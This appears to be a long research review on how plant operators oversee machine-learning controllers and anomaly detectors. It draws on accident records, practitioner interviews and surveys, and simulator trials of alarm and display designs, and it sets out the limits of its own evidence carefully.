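Searches found no official investigation that names a learned model as the cause of a process accident. However, they covered only one recent collection of American accidents and left out obvious sources, namely the AI Incident Database, the OECD's collection of AI incidents, and event reports from power grids. They are therefore weak evidence that no such case exists.

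CSB's *Incident Reports* (2026) describes 13 accidental releases at American plants between July 2020 and May 2025. The releases killed two people, seriously injured ten and caused about $1 billion in property damage. None of the first twelve entries mentions a machine learning model. The last describes a chlorine release in Texas on a day when the company planned to replace a rupture disc, a part that bursts to relieve pressure.

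Most of the causes are physical and ordinary. A refinery in Louisiana installed a valve with Teflon parts, rated for 450°F, in a line carrying oil at 650°F. Workers at a plastics plant heated an ammonia cylinder with its outlet closed, and it exploded. The most expensive accident, a $924 million refinery fire in Martinez, California, started when contract workers unbolted the wrong flange.

Nine of the twelve accidents happened during maintenance, startup or other hands-on work. An optimizer that adjusts reflux during steady operation is not used to choose which flange to open. Learned models may be absent from these reports simply because most of the accidents happened during work for which nobody would use one.

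Twelve cases are also very few. Suppose that one in twenty reportable releases did involve a learned model, and that the reports always mentioned it. The chance that twelve randomly chosen reports would contain no such case is

0.95¹² ≈ 54%

Even if learned models caused 22% of releases, there would be a 5% chance of finding no such case in twelve reports. The reports can rule out a share as high as half, but they provide little evidence about smaller shares.

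The reports also do not always mention what software was running. Each entry has a summary and a probable cause, but no field for the control software or its version. The CSB based the causes on the companies' own investigations. If a company did not check whether a model had changed a setpoint an hour before the incident, the published entry is unlikely to include that information.

The two AI collections would add cases from other countries and industries, but they have a different bias. They rely largely on news coverage, so they are likely to include an accident only if someone knew and said publicly that AI was involved.

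### How a model's mistakes could go unrecorded

CSB's remit covers releases that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. Most mistakes by a learned controller would never get that far, because the plant has other protection. Imagine that learned controllers across an industry choose 1,000 dangerous settings in a year. Operators respond to the resulting alarms and fail one time in ten, and an independent interlock fails one time in a hundred:

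1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 release

If a model chose 1,000 wrong settings, operators might correct 900, interlocks might stop another 99 by shutting equipment down, and one might cause a release. A national record might contain only the release. The plants would probably record the 99 shutdowns as lost production, and many of the 900 corrections might not be recorded at all. Fewer of the model's errors would therefore reach the public record as operators and interlocks got better at catching them.

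Companies can lose track of their own near misses. The fuel gas drum at Toledo had already filled with naphtha in 2019, by the same route. The company investigated but did not install equipment to prevent a repeat, and it did not effectively inform the board operators. At Texas City, two startups in the two years before the explosion had pushed the pressure above the relief valves' limits. Nobody investigated either one, although managers had access to the computer records. Companies could just as easily lose track of a bad recommendation from a machine learning system that an operator rejected.

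Software faults can also look like equipment faults. Eilts and Lynn (2026) discuss this problem for cyber incidents in *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?*, a Control Global column written with the consultant Joe Weiss. They count accidental failures as cyber incidents too. They note that during the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, the Iranians spent more than a year thinking the equipment was malfunctioning. Operations staff can tell that a process is misbehaving but are not trained to suspect a cyber cause, while security staff don't know what normal process behaviour looks like.

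The same split could easily hide a learned model's mistake, because the operator and the data scientist who built the model, perhaps at another company, each have half of the evidence. The operator sees a valve moving too much and calls maintenance, while the data scientist sees inputs and outputs within their usual ranges.

Eilts and Lynn give other reasons for silence that would also apply to learned models. Some suppliers' confidentiality agreements prevent customers with the same equipment from learning about each other's incidents. Companies may avoid a label that triggers reporting duties, worries insurers or delays a restart. The column also cites a category on the US Department of Energy's grid incident form for a complete loss of monitoring or control at a control centre lasting at least 30 minutes. Grid companies have reported more than 200 such events since 2018, of which the department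 classified fewer than five as cyber-related. The category doesn't identify the kind of software that failed.

The column is an opinion piece that advocates a cause. Weiss says a private database records nearly 20 million control system cyber incidents and more than 30,000 deaths, but outsiders cannot check these figures. The definition of an incident is also so broad that it covers almost any fault in a modern instrument. The column's explanation of why companies don't disclose incidents is more convincing than its totals.

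In advisory mode, the last action on record is a person's, so an incident record can miss the model's part in it. Shortly before 5 p.m. on the day of the Toledo fire, an operator began cutting off the light crude oil, which made up about a third of the column's feed, and this set off the final upset. CSB interviewed the staff and found that the operator had done this because they thought the flow was too high with another unit down. If a machine learning model had recommended the cut, a full investigation like this one would probably have found out, but a two-page summary based on the company's own account might record only that an operator had made an abrupt change.

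### Or there may be little to find

The simpler explanation is that few learned models control anything that could cause a major accident. Lawrence and colleagues found few reports of learned models in industrial use. Even allowing for unpublished installations, closed-loop control of a hazardous unit by a neural network seems rare.

Engineers also tightly limit what such controllers can do, as they did at ENEOS and Google. If the ENEOS controller sets its two valves wrongly, it is much more likely to waste steam than to cause a fire.

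With so little use, an empty record is what one would expect whether the models are safe or not. Suppose 20 hazardous units have each run under a learned controller for three years, and that such units normally have a reportable accident once in 200 years. The expected number of accidents is

20 × 3 ÷ 200 = 0.3

and the chance of none is about 74%. If the controllers tripled the accident rate, there would still be a 41% chance of none. These inputs are invented, but the real number of units would have to be much larger before a clean record became reassuring.

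The lack of recorded major accidents involving machine learning probably owes more to low use of learned controllers and tight limits on them than to concealment. A fatal fire at a plant with a learned controller would attract investigators, lawyers and journalists, and the controller would be hard to hide from them. Companies have little reason to publish small errors, though, and those would provide most of the evidence about operator oversight.

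A company could find those errors in its own shutdown records, but it would need to be careful about how it counted them. Suppose an optimizer runs for 8,000 hours of the year and is off for 760. The plant has ten emergency shutdowns with it on and six with it off:

| | Optimizer on | Optimizer off |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 8,000 | 760 |
| Shutdowns, by its state at the time | 10 | 6 |
| Shutdowns per 1,000 hours | 1.3 | 7.9 |
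| Shutdowns, by its state an hour earlier | 15 | 1 |
| Shutdowns per 1,000 hours | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Krebsbach and Musliner found that operators typically switch advanced control off when a situation becomes abnormal. In this example, they switched the optimizer off shortly before five of the six shutdowns that were recorded with it off. The plant therefore looks about six times safer with the optimizer on if shutdowns are grouped by its state at the moment of shutdown, but the advantage disappears if they are grouped by its state an hour earlier. The optimizer may have caused those five upsets, or it may only have been running when a pump failed. To find out, engineers would need the settings it chose in that hour and a record of which ones the operator had changed.

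## What operators and engineers say in interviews and surveys

Interviews can show what operators thought of a model's output, which shutdown records seldom do. But most of the people interviewed have been engineers, security specialists and suppliers rather than console operators. They influence whether a plant gets a machine-learning detector, and they often speak for the operators who would have to use it.

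### Diagnosis is harder than detection

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, studied why so few plants use AI to detect attacks when it can detect them in research. They interviewed 18 people who worked on protecting industrial control systems. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer works from a list of questions but can follow up on the answers. A poster on the interviews, by Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, lists engineers, vendors and consultants among those interviewed. The 2025 paper's subtitle includes the phrase "the Operators' Perspective", so "operators" there must include more than the people at the console.

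The interviewees described three stages of work. Before an incident, someone sets up the detection system. During the incident, people diagnose the alarm and coordinate the operators' response. Afterwards, someone reviews the alarm data and improves the rules. Researchers have mostly offered machine learning for the first stage, but the interviewees often struggled with later tasks such as diagnosis. Fung and colleagues therefore propose building AI tools for those tasks.

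In a hypothetical incident, a fault takes 5 minutes to trigger an alarm, 40 to diagnose and 15 to fix. A detector that is twice as fast would save two and a half minutes, while a tool that halves diagnosis time would save 20.

The interviews show that people want help with diagnosis, but not that anyone can yet provide it. The same researchers' technical tests showed that learned detectors are bad at diagnosis.

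The interviewees also named barriers to adoption, including limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. The poster also lists regulatory requirements and technical capability. Limited data can rule out a detector before anyone has to decide whether to trust it. For example, if a plant saves one reading a minute, its records can't show that a valve now takes 14 seconds to move instead of 8, and a model trained on those records can't learn the difference.

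Low trust in vendors is harder to interpret because some interviewees were vendors. The reports may come from engineers who bought a product that didn't work or from vendors whose customers turned down a product that did.

Eighteen interviews are enough to discover most common problems but not to measure how common they are. If one practitioner in ten has a certain problem, the chance that at least one of 18 randomly chosen people has it is

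1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But if 9 of the 18 mentioned it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 74%, even with a random sample.

Fung and colleagues recommend building trust through interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how a model works. ENEOS's six months of manual entry were somewhat similar, and its operators came to trust the controller. However, a pilot mostly shows how a model behaves in normal operation. If a plant has a serious fault once every two years on average, a six-month pilot has a 78% chance of including none. Replaying recordings of old faults would give practitioners better evidence for deciding whether to trust the model.

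### Who answers the alerts?

For *Practical Barriers in Implementing Intrusion Detection Systems in Control Systems* (2023), Storm and Hagen asked similar questions at Norwegian power companies. An intrusion detection system checks for signs of an attack, usually in network traffic or computer logs rather than in temperatures and flows. The paper doesn't describe the companies' systems as machine learning, so it is mainly useful for understanding what happens after any detector raises an alert.

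Six security experts took part in five interview sessions, two with power producers, two with grid companies and one with the energy industry's national computer emergency response team (CERT). The experts saw a shortage of people as the main barrier. They mentioned a lack of time for tuning, uncertainty about how to handle alerts, and no staff outside working hours. At one company, people handled alerts voluntarily because there was no shift schedule. The interview notes record the view that evenings and nights "have always been ok".

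That may be true, but it is like an operator's trust in a model that has worked on quiet nights. A 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the week. If attacks come at random times, a detector catches 95% of them and nobody answers outside working hours, only about 23% of attacks will get a prompt response. Volunteers raise that figure, but nobody knows by how much. Staffing one position around the clock takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, which is a lot for a small utility.

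Storm and Hagen could compare the interviews with government inspections. Norway's energy regulator carried out 25 audits of control systems between 2013 and 2022, and 15 of them covered intrusion detection. The inspectors noted these shortcomings:

| Shortcoming | Times noted |
|---|---|
| Installation still under way | 3 |
| No detection and no plans for it | 2 |
| Detection in only part of the system | 2 |
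| No procedure for responding to security events | 3 |
| Too few people to handle events | 2 |
| No procedure for handling software errors | 2 |
| No procedure for alerting the CERT | 1 |

The first three rows are about having a detector and total 7, while the other four are about what people do with its output and total 8. The numbers are small, but they come from inspectors rather than from staff describing their own work, and they support the view that buying a detector is perhaps half of the job.

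Some experts saw great value in buying detection as a service from suppliers, and others saw none. One comment was that only companies using a supplier had detection and response around the clock. Another was that a company using a supplier still needs its own skilled people.

Staff also used the systems a lot for troubleshooting that had little to do with attacks, and according to one comment, the errors they fixed this way covered the whole cost. People may accept a detector more readily if it helps them with everyday faults, since they then have a reason to look at it between attacks.

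One expert asked how to show alerts to operators of the industrial system at all. This is a basic problem for oversight, because the security team may receive the alert while only the operator can safely change the process. An operator who never sees the alert can't check it or act on it.

The sample probably makes the companies look better than average. Storm and Hagen contacted ten companies, and five declined. Some had no time, some were uncomfortable sharing sensitive information, and some feared the researchers' institute would use their answers in a later audit, despite being promised otherwise. A company with weak detection has more reason to fear an audit. Also, a single interviewer took notes instead of making transcripts, although interviewees reviewed the main answers at the end.

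### Few surveys reach the console

Searches found no survey from 2025 or 2026 of console operators at refineries, pipelines or power grids. The closest recent surveys cover security staff. SANS, a company that sells security training, surveyed 330 professionals across various industries in 2025. It found that organisations now detect incidents faster but still recover slowly, which fits what the 18 interviewees said about the work after detection. Fewer than 15% of organisations had advanced controls on remote access, such as recording sessions or approving access in real time. At the others, a supplier might be able to log in and adjust a model while leaving little record for the plant's engineers to review.

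Parsons (2025), who teaches industrial security for SANS and runs a company in the field, also reports that unclear authority delays incident response and that only about one organisation in eight has full visibility. This is plausible and fits the Norwegian audits, but Parsons sells training in incident response and so has an interest in finding that companies need it. Nunes, Kayan and colleagues, in *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems*, likewise interviewed industrial security experts, with the aim of making plants more likely to deploy a machine learning defence. Security experts can explain what would persuade them to install one, but they are poorly placed to say whether an operator would check its alarms during a process upset.

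Surveys of power grid operators are lacking partly because few AI tools are available to them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures (2025)* describes AI decision support in the control rooms of transmission companies as "still in its infancy". One of the first such tools in use, GridOptions, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. Most grid operators have never worked with anything like it, so a survey today would mainly collect their expectations. These matter when a company wants to introduce a tool, but they are weak evidence of how people will behave after using it for a year.

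Ships' crews also watch automated systems and step in when necessary. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed maritime professionals about an AI assistant that helps ships avoid collisions. Respondents were generally positive about technology, and older and younger people did not clearly differ in their openness to it. They valued the assistant's support for decisions and situation awareness, but worried about its reliability, about relying on it too much and about losing their expertise, a worry Bainbridge raised in 1983.

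Participants' trust in the assistant stayed about the same across scenarios, while their ratings of its explanations varied more. Stable trust was appropriate only if the assistant was equally reliable in every scenario, because people need to trust an aid less where it is weaker. To tell whether it was, researchers would need a record of how often the assistant was right, not just questionnaire answers.

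*Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that plant operators and maintenance technicians will turn software off the first time it gives false output they can't explain. This is an assertion, not a survey result. It fits the operators who switch off model predictive control whenever they don't understand it. It fits the life-support experiment less well, since participants who saw an early failure became more careful but kept using the aid. However, those participants had no reason to fear for their jobs and couldn't go back to a control system they had known for ten years.

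### How researchers and practitioners describe oversight

Researchers and practitioners may not mean the same thing by oversight. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* describes work by Clemmensen, Moghaddam and Nørbjerg, who reviewed 60 papers on industrial systems with a human in the loop and interviewed experts from industry. They found systematic differences between the academic literature's concepts of trust, oversight and control and the experts' experience of them. The survey cites this as a sign that theory is well ahead of field testing, but it doesn't describe the differences.

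In the Norwegian interviews, the experts talked about shift schedules, tuning and who would pick up an alert in the evening. Academic accounts of oversight tend to start with a person who has an output to judge, and ask whether that person understands it and has the power to reject it. Both concerns matter, but a company could meet the academic conditions for every employee and still have nobody at work when an alert arrives.

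Respondents also use terms differently. The Norwegian experts counted firewall logs and antivirus software as detection systems, whereas Storm and Hagen had expected the term to mean dedicated intrusion detection. An earlier study had found high compliance with Norway's rules on intrusion detection, even though researchers had found few systems ready for use. Looser definitions may partly explain this contradiction. The survey question "Do you use AI to detect anomalies?" could produce misleading results for the same reason, because one engineer might count a fitted curve from 1995 and another only a neural network.

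Explanations are another example. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* points out that methods such as SHAP make sense to data scientists but seldom tell people on the factory floor what to do. A researcher could therefore report that a detector explains its alarms while an operator says it doesn't, and both would be telling the truth.

### Distrust in interviews, over-reliance in experiments

Practitioners report low trust in vendors' technology, yet many participants in the life-support experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. These findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different tools. The interviews were about detectors, which can give hundreds of false alarms for each real one, while the aid in the experiment had always been right until then. It makes sense to doubt such detectors and grow used to relying on such an aid, and one operator could easily do both during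 the same shift. This explanation has the best support because the simulator experiments found both doubt and reliance.

The studies also involved different people at different times. Fung and colleagues interviewed people who help decide whether to adopt a tool, while the students in the experiments had to work with the aid they were given. If the most sceptical companies never install a learned model, the operators who do use one will be more trusting, on average, than the interviews suggest. Trust can also grow with use, as it did at ENEOS.

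"Distrust" can also mean several things. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* describes a model, CalTruIAS, that divides trust into competence, benevolence and integrity. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* reports that workers and works councils fear surveillance and replacement by machines. Someone with those fears doubts the company's benevolence, but not necessarily the model's competence, and may accept every setting the model recommends while hoping that management will get rid of it. A questionnaire that combines all the answers into one trust score would record this person as sceptical.

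Finally, people may not do what they say. An operator may intend to check every recommendation but not manage it with 55 alarms on the console. The formaldehyde experiment and *Looks Fine to Me* both suggested that people may also be poor judges of their own oversight.

None of these studies asked console operators how they treat a model's advice and then measured what the same operators did. A plant could make this comparison during ordinary simulator training. Before the session, each operator would predict how many of ten wrong recommendations they would reject. The trainer would then mix ten wrong recommendations with a larger number of right ones and count how many of each the operator rejected. If the operators predicted nine on average and rejected six, managers would know how far to discount operators' answers to the next survey.

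## Which alarm and display designs have been shown to help

Operators can check only the information the plant gives them. Engineers decide which alarms sound, how the screen arranges them and when a model's advice appears. Researchers have tested some alternative designs with working operators on training simulators. Most of these trials used conventional controls and alarms, but the results apply reasonably well to machine learning, because an operator has to notice and diagnose a bad setting whether it came from a PID loop or a neural network.

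### Giving each alarm a reason

Alarm rationalization is the usual way to clean up an alarm system. A team goes through the alarms one by one and writes down what causes each, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it. A signal that calls for no action shouldn't be an alarm. An invented review for the distillation column might look like this:

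| Proposed alarm | Cause | Consequence | Operator's action | Time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure | Lost cooling water | Relief valve opens | Cut the reboiler steam | 8 minutes | Keep |
| Very high pressure | Lost cooling water | Relief valve opens | Cut the reboiler steam | 20 seconds | Leave to an interlock |
| Spare pump stopped | Someone switched it off | None | None | – | Remove |
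| Readings unlike the training data | Leak, bad sensor or new feedstock | Unknown | Unclear | Unknown | Find a useful first action, or send it to an engineer |

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Safety Centre of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, stresses that the team reviewing the alarms needs operators' feedback. It also suggests replaying the past month's or year's alarms to see how many would have sounded under the proposed settings. A full review takes a lot of work, so an existing plant may start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly.

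Rationalizing alarms with fixed settings mostly helps during quiet periods. *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood* explains that engineers set alarms for full production, so an upset makes many of them sound at once. When a unit shuts down, for example, every low-flow alarm goes off even though the operator wants low flow. Plants that rationalized their alarms this way typically had better average alarm rates but, in most cases, no real improvement during floods. State-based alarms are meant to solve this by changing with the condition of the unit, so that a low-flow alarm stays silent after a planned shutdown.

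### Where the benchmarks come from

Two documents supply the usual targets for alarm rates. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre combines them roughly as follows, for one operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
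| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or so | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | – |

These figures predate the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, published in November 2024. ISA last updated its standard in 2016 and has begun work on a third revision.

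The target of one alarm per ten minutes rests on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to evaluate an alarm, act on it and see the process recover, according to the IChemE Safety Centre. When EEMUA first published such limits in 1999, the evidence was largely the alarm rates that plants already had. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a survey of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation. An HSE study found five, with monthly peaks of 31 to 50 at nearly all consoles. Such surveys measure how many alarms operators received, not how many they could handle.

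The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant owners and automation suppliers, commissioned experiments at Louisiana State University. Students on a pipeline simulator responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20. Researchers then tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers for an hour at each of several higher rates. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* reports that 25 took part. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms per ten minutes and almost 26 seconds at 30.

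At 26 seconds each, a person can handle about 23 alarms in ten minutes. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by seven every ten minutes, and a queue did form at that rate in the study. The professionals kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. They were about twice as fast as the students at 20 alarms per ten minutes, but no faster at 10 alarms. A plant that compares experienced and novice operators only at low alarm rates could easily miss the effect of experience.

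Chemical Processing concludes that the published limits are conservative. That is fair for people who only answer alarms, as in these experiments, but a console operator also runs the process, talks to the field crew and keeps records. Some alarms also need much more than 26 seconds of thought. The controllers at San Pedro Bay spent two hours comparing flow meters by hand and still hadn't settled whether the oil was leaking.

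A plant can come close to the benchmark and still have operators who ignore alarms, so a manager can't tell from the rate alone whether operators believe them. HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that before a fatal explosion at an Australian gas plant in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms that came at 300 to 400 a day. If one console received them all, that was an average of 2.1 to 2.8 per ten minutes, just over the limit.

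### Fewer alarms and the same flaring

In July 2026 the automation supplier Emerson (2026) announced that its software had helped the Rompetrol refinery at Navodari, Romania, cut its alarms by more than 95%, from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000. Engineers used the software to find alarms that chattered or never switched off, and tested changes to limits, priorities and suppression rules against plant data.

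A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so 50,000 alarms come to about 12 per period for the whole refinery. That would meet the one-alarm target if at least 12 operators shared them evenly, but Emerson doesn't give the number of consoles. Emerson sells the software, and its announcement has no figures on how quickly operators responded, how many alarms they missed or how many upsets they resolved. An engineer can reduce the alarm count by widening limits, including limits that used to give a useful warning.

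The refinery also extended its alarm history from four or five days to nearly two months. This may matter more for oversight than the 95%, because nobody can use records that disappear within a week to calculate how often operators dismiss true alarms.

*Alarm Information in Fault Diagnosis* proposes better measures of success, such as the time to a diagnosis, its quality, and the number and success of control actions. A trial at a Canadian ethylene plant, described in Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, came close to using these measures. Eleven working operators dealt with a failed refrigeration compressor on the plant's training simulator. During each scenario, a valve stayed open after the operator tried to close it, but the screen showed it as closed, and the operator had to discover this while shutting the plant down.

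Each operator went through four versions in random order. The upset produced either about 250 alarms or, with state-based alarms, about five. Separately, the shutdown took the operator either about 120 moves or, when a program called safe park did most of the work, about eight. Neither aid involved machine learning.

Cutting the alarms from 250 to five significantly reduced the workload that operators reported, but the operators still flared about the same amount of gas. The researchers counted flaring from the first alarm until the operator found the bad valve, so the result suggests that operators took about as long to find it with five alarms as with 250. This makes sense, since removing 245 alarms gave them no information about the valve. They had to notice that other readings didn't fit with a closed valve, much as the operators at Milford Haven would have had to.

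Safe park reduced workload and flaring. It may have given operators more time to look for the fault, or it may have limited flaring directly by isolating the plant faster. The plant had used safe park for about 20 years, so operators were probably out of practice at making all 120 moves themselves. They also knew in advance that a valve would fail, which made them more alert than they would be on an ordinary night.

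The journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022), sounds more favourable to alarm reduction, because it reports that both alarm management and automation significantly affected workload and performance. However, the statistical test combined the two outcomes, so it could give a significant result even if only one of them had changed. The paper's highlights list lower workload for smart alarms, and both lower workload and better performance for automation.

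### Displays that show how readings fit together

A screen can make it easier for an operator to notice that readings disagree. The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a research group led by Honeywell, designed displays for this purpose. The displays show the whole unit and its details side by side, plot trends continuously, and use colour only for things that need attention.

Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) describes a 2004 comparison of 21 operators at a North American ethylene site. Ten came from a unit with traditional displays, which showed one window per screen, and 11 from a unit that already had the new displays. Both groups handled matching upsets, based on past incidents, on their own unit's simulator.

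| | Traditional display | ASM display |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the problem before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Average time to finish | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Dealt with the upset successfully | 70% | 96% |

The share of failures fell from 30% to 4%. The detection figures matter most for overseeing a learned model, because a model that is confidently wrong may not set off an alarm. An operator then has to notice that a trend looks odd, and operators with the new displays did so nearly five times as often.

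However, the operators came from different units and were not randomly assigned to displays, so differences in training, supervision or the units themselves could explain part of the gap. The article says the groups had equal skill and faced equivalent upsets, but its author worked with the consortium. The new displays also differed from the old ones in so many ways that we can't tell whether the trends, the colours or the layout helped. But both groups had used their own displays for years, so novelty can't explain the result.

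Ecological interfaces go further and show the physical constraints of the process. For instance, a display for the tower at Texas City could have drawn the flow in and the flow out as two bars and shown the difference as accumulating liquid, so the operator wouldn't have had to think of subtracting one from the other. A falling level reading next to 660 barrels an hour of accumulation would have looked wrong at once.

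Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, tested two such displays with professional operators on an industrial simulator. One showed only how the process works physically, and the other added information about the operators' tasks. With either display, operators finished faster and made fewer control actions than colleagues using the plant's current screens. Only those with the combined display also diagnosed faults better and earned higher performance scores. Operators seem to have needed the task information to improve their diagnoses.

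A display that calculates balances depends on the sensors it uses. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually added noise to sensors in a simulated heating and flow process. People with an ecological interface still reached their targets significantly faster at every noise level. This is encouraging, but noisy readings jump around the true value, so people can average them by eye. A thermocouple that always reads 3 degrees low gives a steady line, and an ecological display would reveal the error only if it also used readings from other sensors.

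### Alarm lists during a flood

Most control systems list alarms in the order in which they arrive. During an alarm flood, the list scrolls faster than anyone can read it, and important alarms drop off the page. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes the ASM Consortium's test of alternatives with 45 operators from four of Sasol's synthetic fuel plants in South Africa. One alternative gave each equipment area a row, with new alarms appearing on the right as on a trend chart. The operator could select a row to see only that area's alarms.

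The simulated floods averaged 110 alarms in ten minutes, but only about 30 were distinct and the rest were repeats. Operators had to identify where the problem was, which alarms mattered and what condition caused them. Their two hours of training included a strategy of choosing one equipment area at a time and looking for a pattern in its alarms.

Operators who followed the strategy more closely did better with every display, and following it helped more with the time-based display than with the traditional list. But many operators went back to their old habits and treated all the displays as one long list. Some thought they were doing better this way because they didn't know about the alarms they had missed, and the training had given them no feedback on their performance.

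In *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries*, Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) report that, among 24 certified operators, those who applied the strategy to the new display responded to more events and made fewer false responses than those with the traditional list. The same research team wrote both accounts, which probably overlap, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. The comparison also combines a new display with a new way of working, so a plant that installs the display without the training might get very little from it.

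Sasol then put the time-based display in a control room for three months. All the operators at one console and half of those at the other chose to use it, and they asked to keep it after the trial. This shows that they liked it in real work, but preference is weaker evidence than performance, because operators at San Pedro Bay and elsewhere have been comfortable with arrangements that worked badly for them.

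Sorting alarms by priority is a simpler remedy. In the Louisiana experiments, when alarms came at a rate of 20 per ten minutes, students responded faster if the list grouped them by priority. Grouping helped professionals less, although 80% of them preferred it. The professionals saw far fewer high-priority alarms than the students did, which may explain the difference.

The formaldehyde experiment offers a cleaner comparison of priorities, though with students. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 people into four groups:

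| Group | Alarm list | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | Paper |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen, plus the AI adviser |

In a follow-up paper, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that the group without alarm priorities took longer to react and respond than the others. They also acknowledged more alarms and opened more screens, and some followed the procedure for the wrong alarm before finding the right one. Screen-based procedures didn't have such a clear advantage. Group 2, which had coloured alarms and paper procedures, rated its procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups did. Although these ratings don't measure performance, plants shouldn't assume that moving a paper procedure onto a screen will help.

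Small details of a display can also do harm. The simulator's "close" button and emergency shutdown button were both blue, and one participant shut down the plant while trying to close a window.

### Alarms that show how likely they are to be true

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, shows how strong the evidence of a problem is, so operators can reserve a costly response for the alarms most likely to be real.

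The independent check on the imaginary pipeline detector, which confirmed most real alarms and few false ones, could sort the alarms into two grades:

| Grade | Real alarms in five years | False alarms in five years | Chance that an alarm is real | Stopping pays if it avoids a loss of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 0.90 | 13 | About 1 in 15 | $720,000 |
| Unconfirmed | 0.05 | 247 | About 1 in 5,200 | $260 million |

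The last column assumes, as before, that a needless stop costs $50,000. With a single grade, the threshold was about $13.7 million. The grades therefore justify different actions, perhaps an immediate stop for a confirmed alarm and a quick check for an unconfirmed one. Unlike a filter that deletes unconfirmed alarms, a graded system leaves some chance of catching the few real leaks among them.

Engineers would have to choose the labels carefully. If an alarm labelled "likely leak" were false 14 times out of 15, controllers would soon learn to discount it. But if the label were "7% chance of a leak", they might think it acceptable to keep pumping, even though stopping is clearly worthwhile. The percentage is also hard to estimate on a line that leaks once in five years, and it would become wrong if the meters or the oil changed.

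None of the operator trials above included graded alarms. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek found that many people in simulated plant work ignored alarms that were mostly false. Operators might ignore lower-grade alarms too, and miss the few real leaks among them.

### Explaining a model's alarm

Another approach adds an explanation to the existing alarm. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes University of Bristol research that used recordings from the SWaT water-treatment plant. Two anomaly detectors together caught 40 of the 41 attacks, and methods such as SHAP and LIME then estimated which sensors had contributed to each alarm. The researchers recommend running both detectors because each caught attacks that the other missed, but the operator would then also get false alarms from both.

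A security specialist quoted in the article expects such explanations to make operators' decisions more accurate and efficient. The evaluation used recordings, so it can't support that claim. The claim is also somewhat doubtful, because even the best detectors in Fung and colleagues' tests usually ranked the wrong instrument first. If each check takes a minute, an operator working down such a list would spend ten minutes on healthy instruments in about a third of cases.

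An operator may need a normative or contrastive explanation rather than a list of the most influential sensors. A normative explanation compares the present readings with a typical example, such as the pattern of flow and pressure in past leaks. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons the model chose one diagnosis over another. For the controllers at Marshall, "leak" would have been less useful than "leak and not column separation, because the line is flat here and the missing oil has not come back". They could have checked both reasons from their desks. A list of sensors would have left them to work out the reasons themselves.

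More information can also confuse operators. In the formaldehyde experiment, the AI adviser's suggestions appeared next to the written procedures, and some participants who tried to follow both thought the two conflicted. Amazu and colleagues saw these participants stop using the adviser. Several participants didn't notice the suggestions immediately, and some skipped crucial steps while using the adviser. An explanation would give operators one more thing to attend to on the same screen.

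### Asking the operator first

A system could also hide its diagnosis until the operator has entered one, for example by choosing from "leak", "meter fault", "column separation" and "don't know". This keeps the operator in practice. It also creates a record of the operator's independent first decisions. Researchers use such records to measure reliance, and plants almost never have them.

The life-support experiment gives some indirect support for asking people for their own diagnosis before showing them the aid's. When the aid was wrong, people did much worse with it than without it, so many of those who followed it would presumably have reached the right answer by themselves. A system that asked first would at least have got that answer from them, though they might still have abandoned it on seeing the aid's diagnosis. The experiment didn't test this order, so we don't know how many would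 have changed their answer.

Asking operators for their diagnosis first takes time, and an operator with an alarm every 20 seconds can't fill in a form for each one. It would also lose some of the speed gained from the AI adviser in the formaldehyde experiment. The analyst at Marshall settled on column separation within minutes and stuck to it all night, and a screen that recorded the diagnosis might have made it harder to give up. It would be safer to ask again whenever new evidence arrives, and to ask only about decisions that can wait a few minutes.

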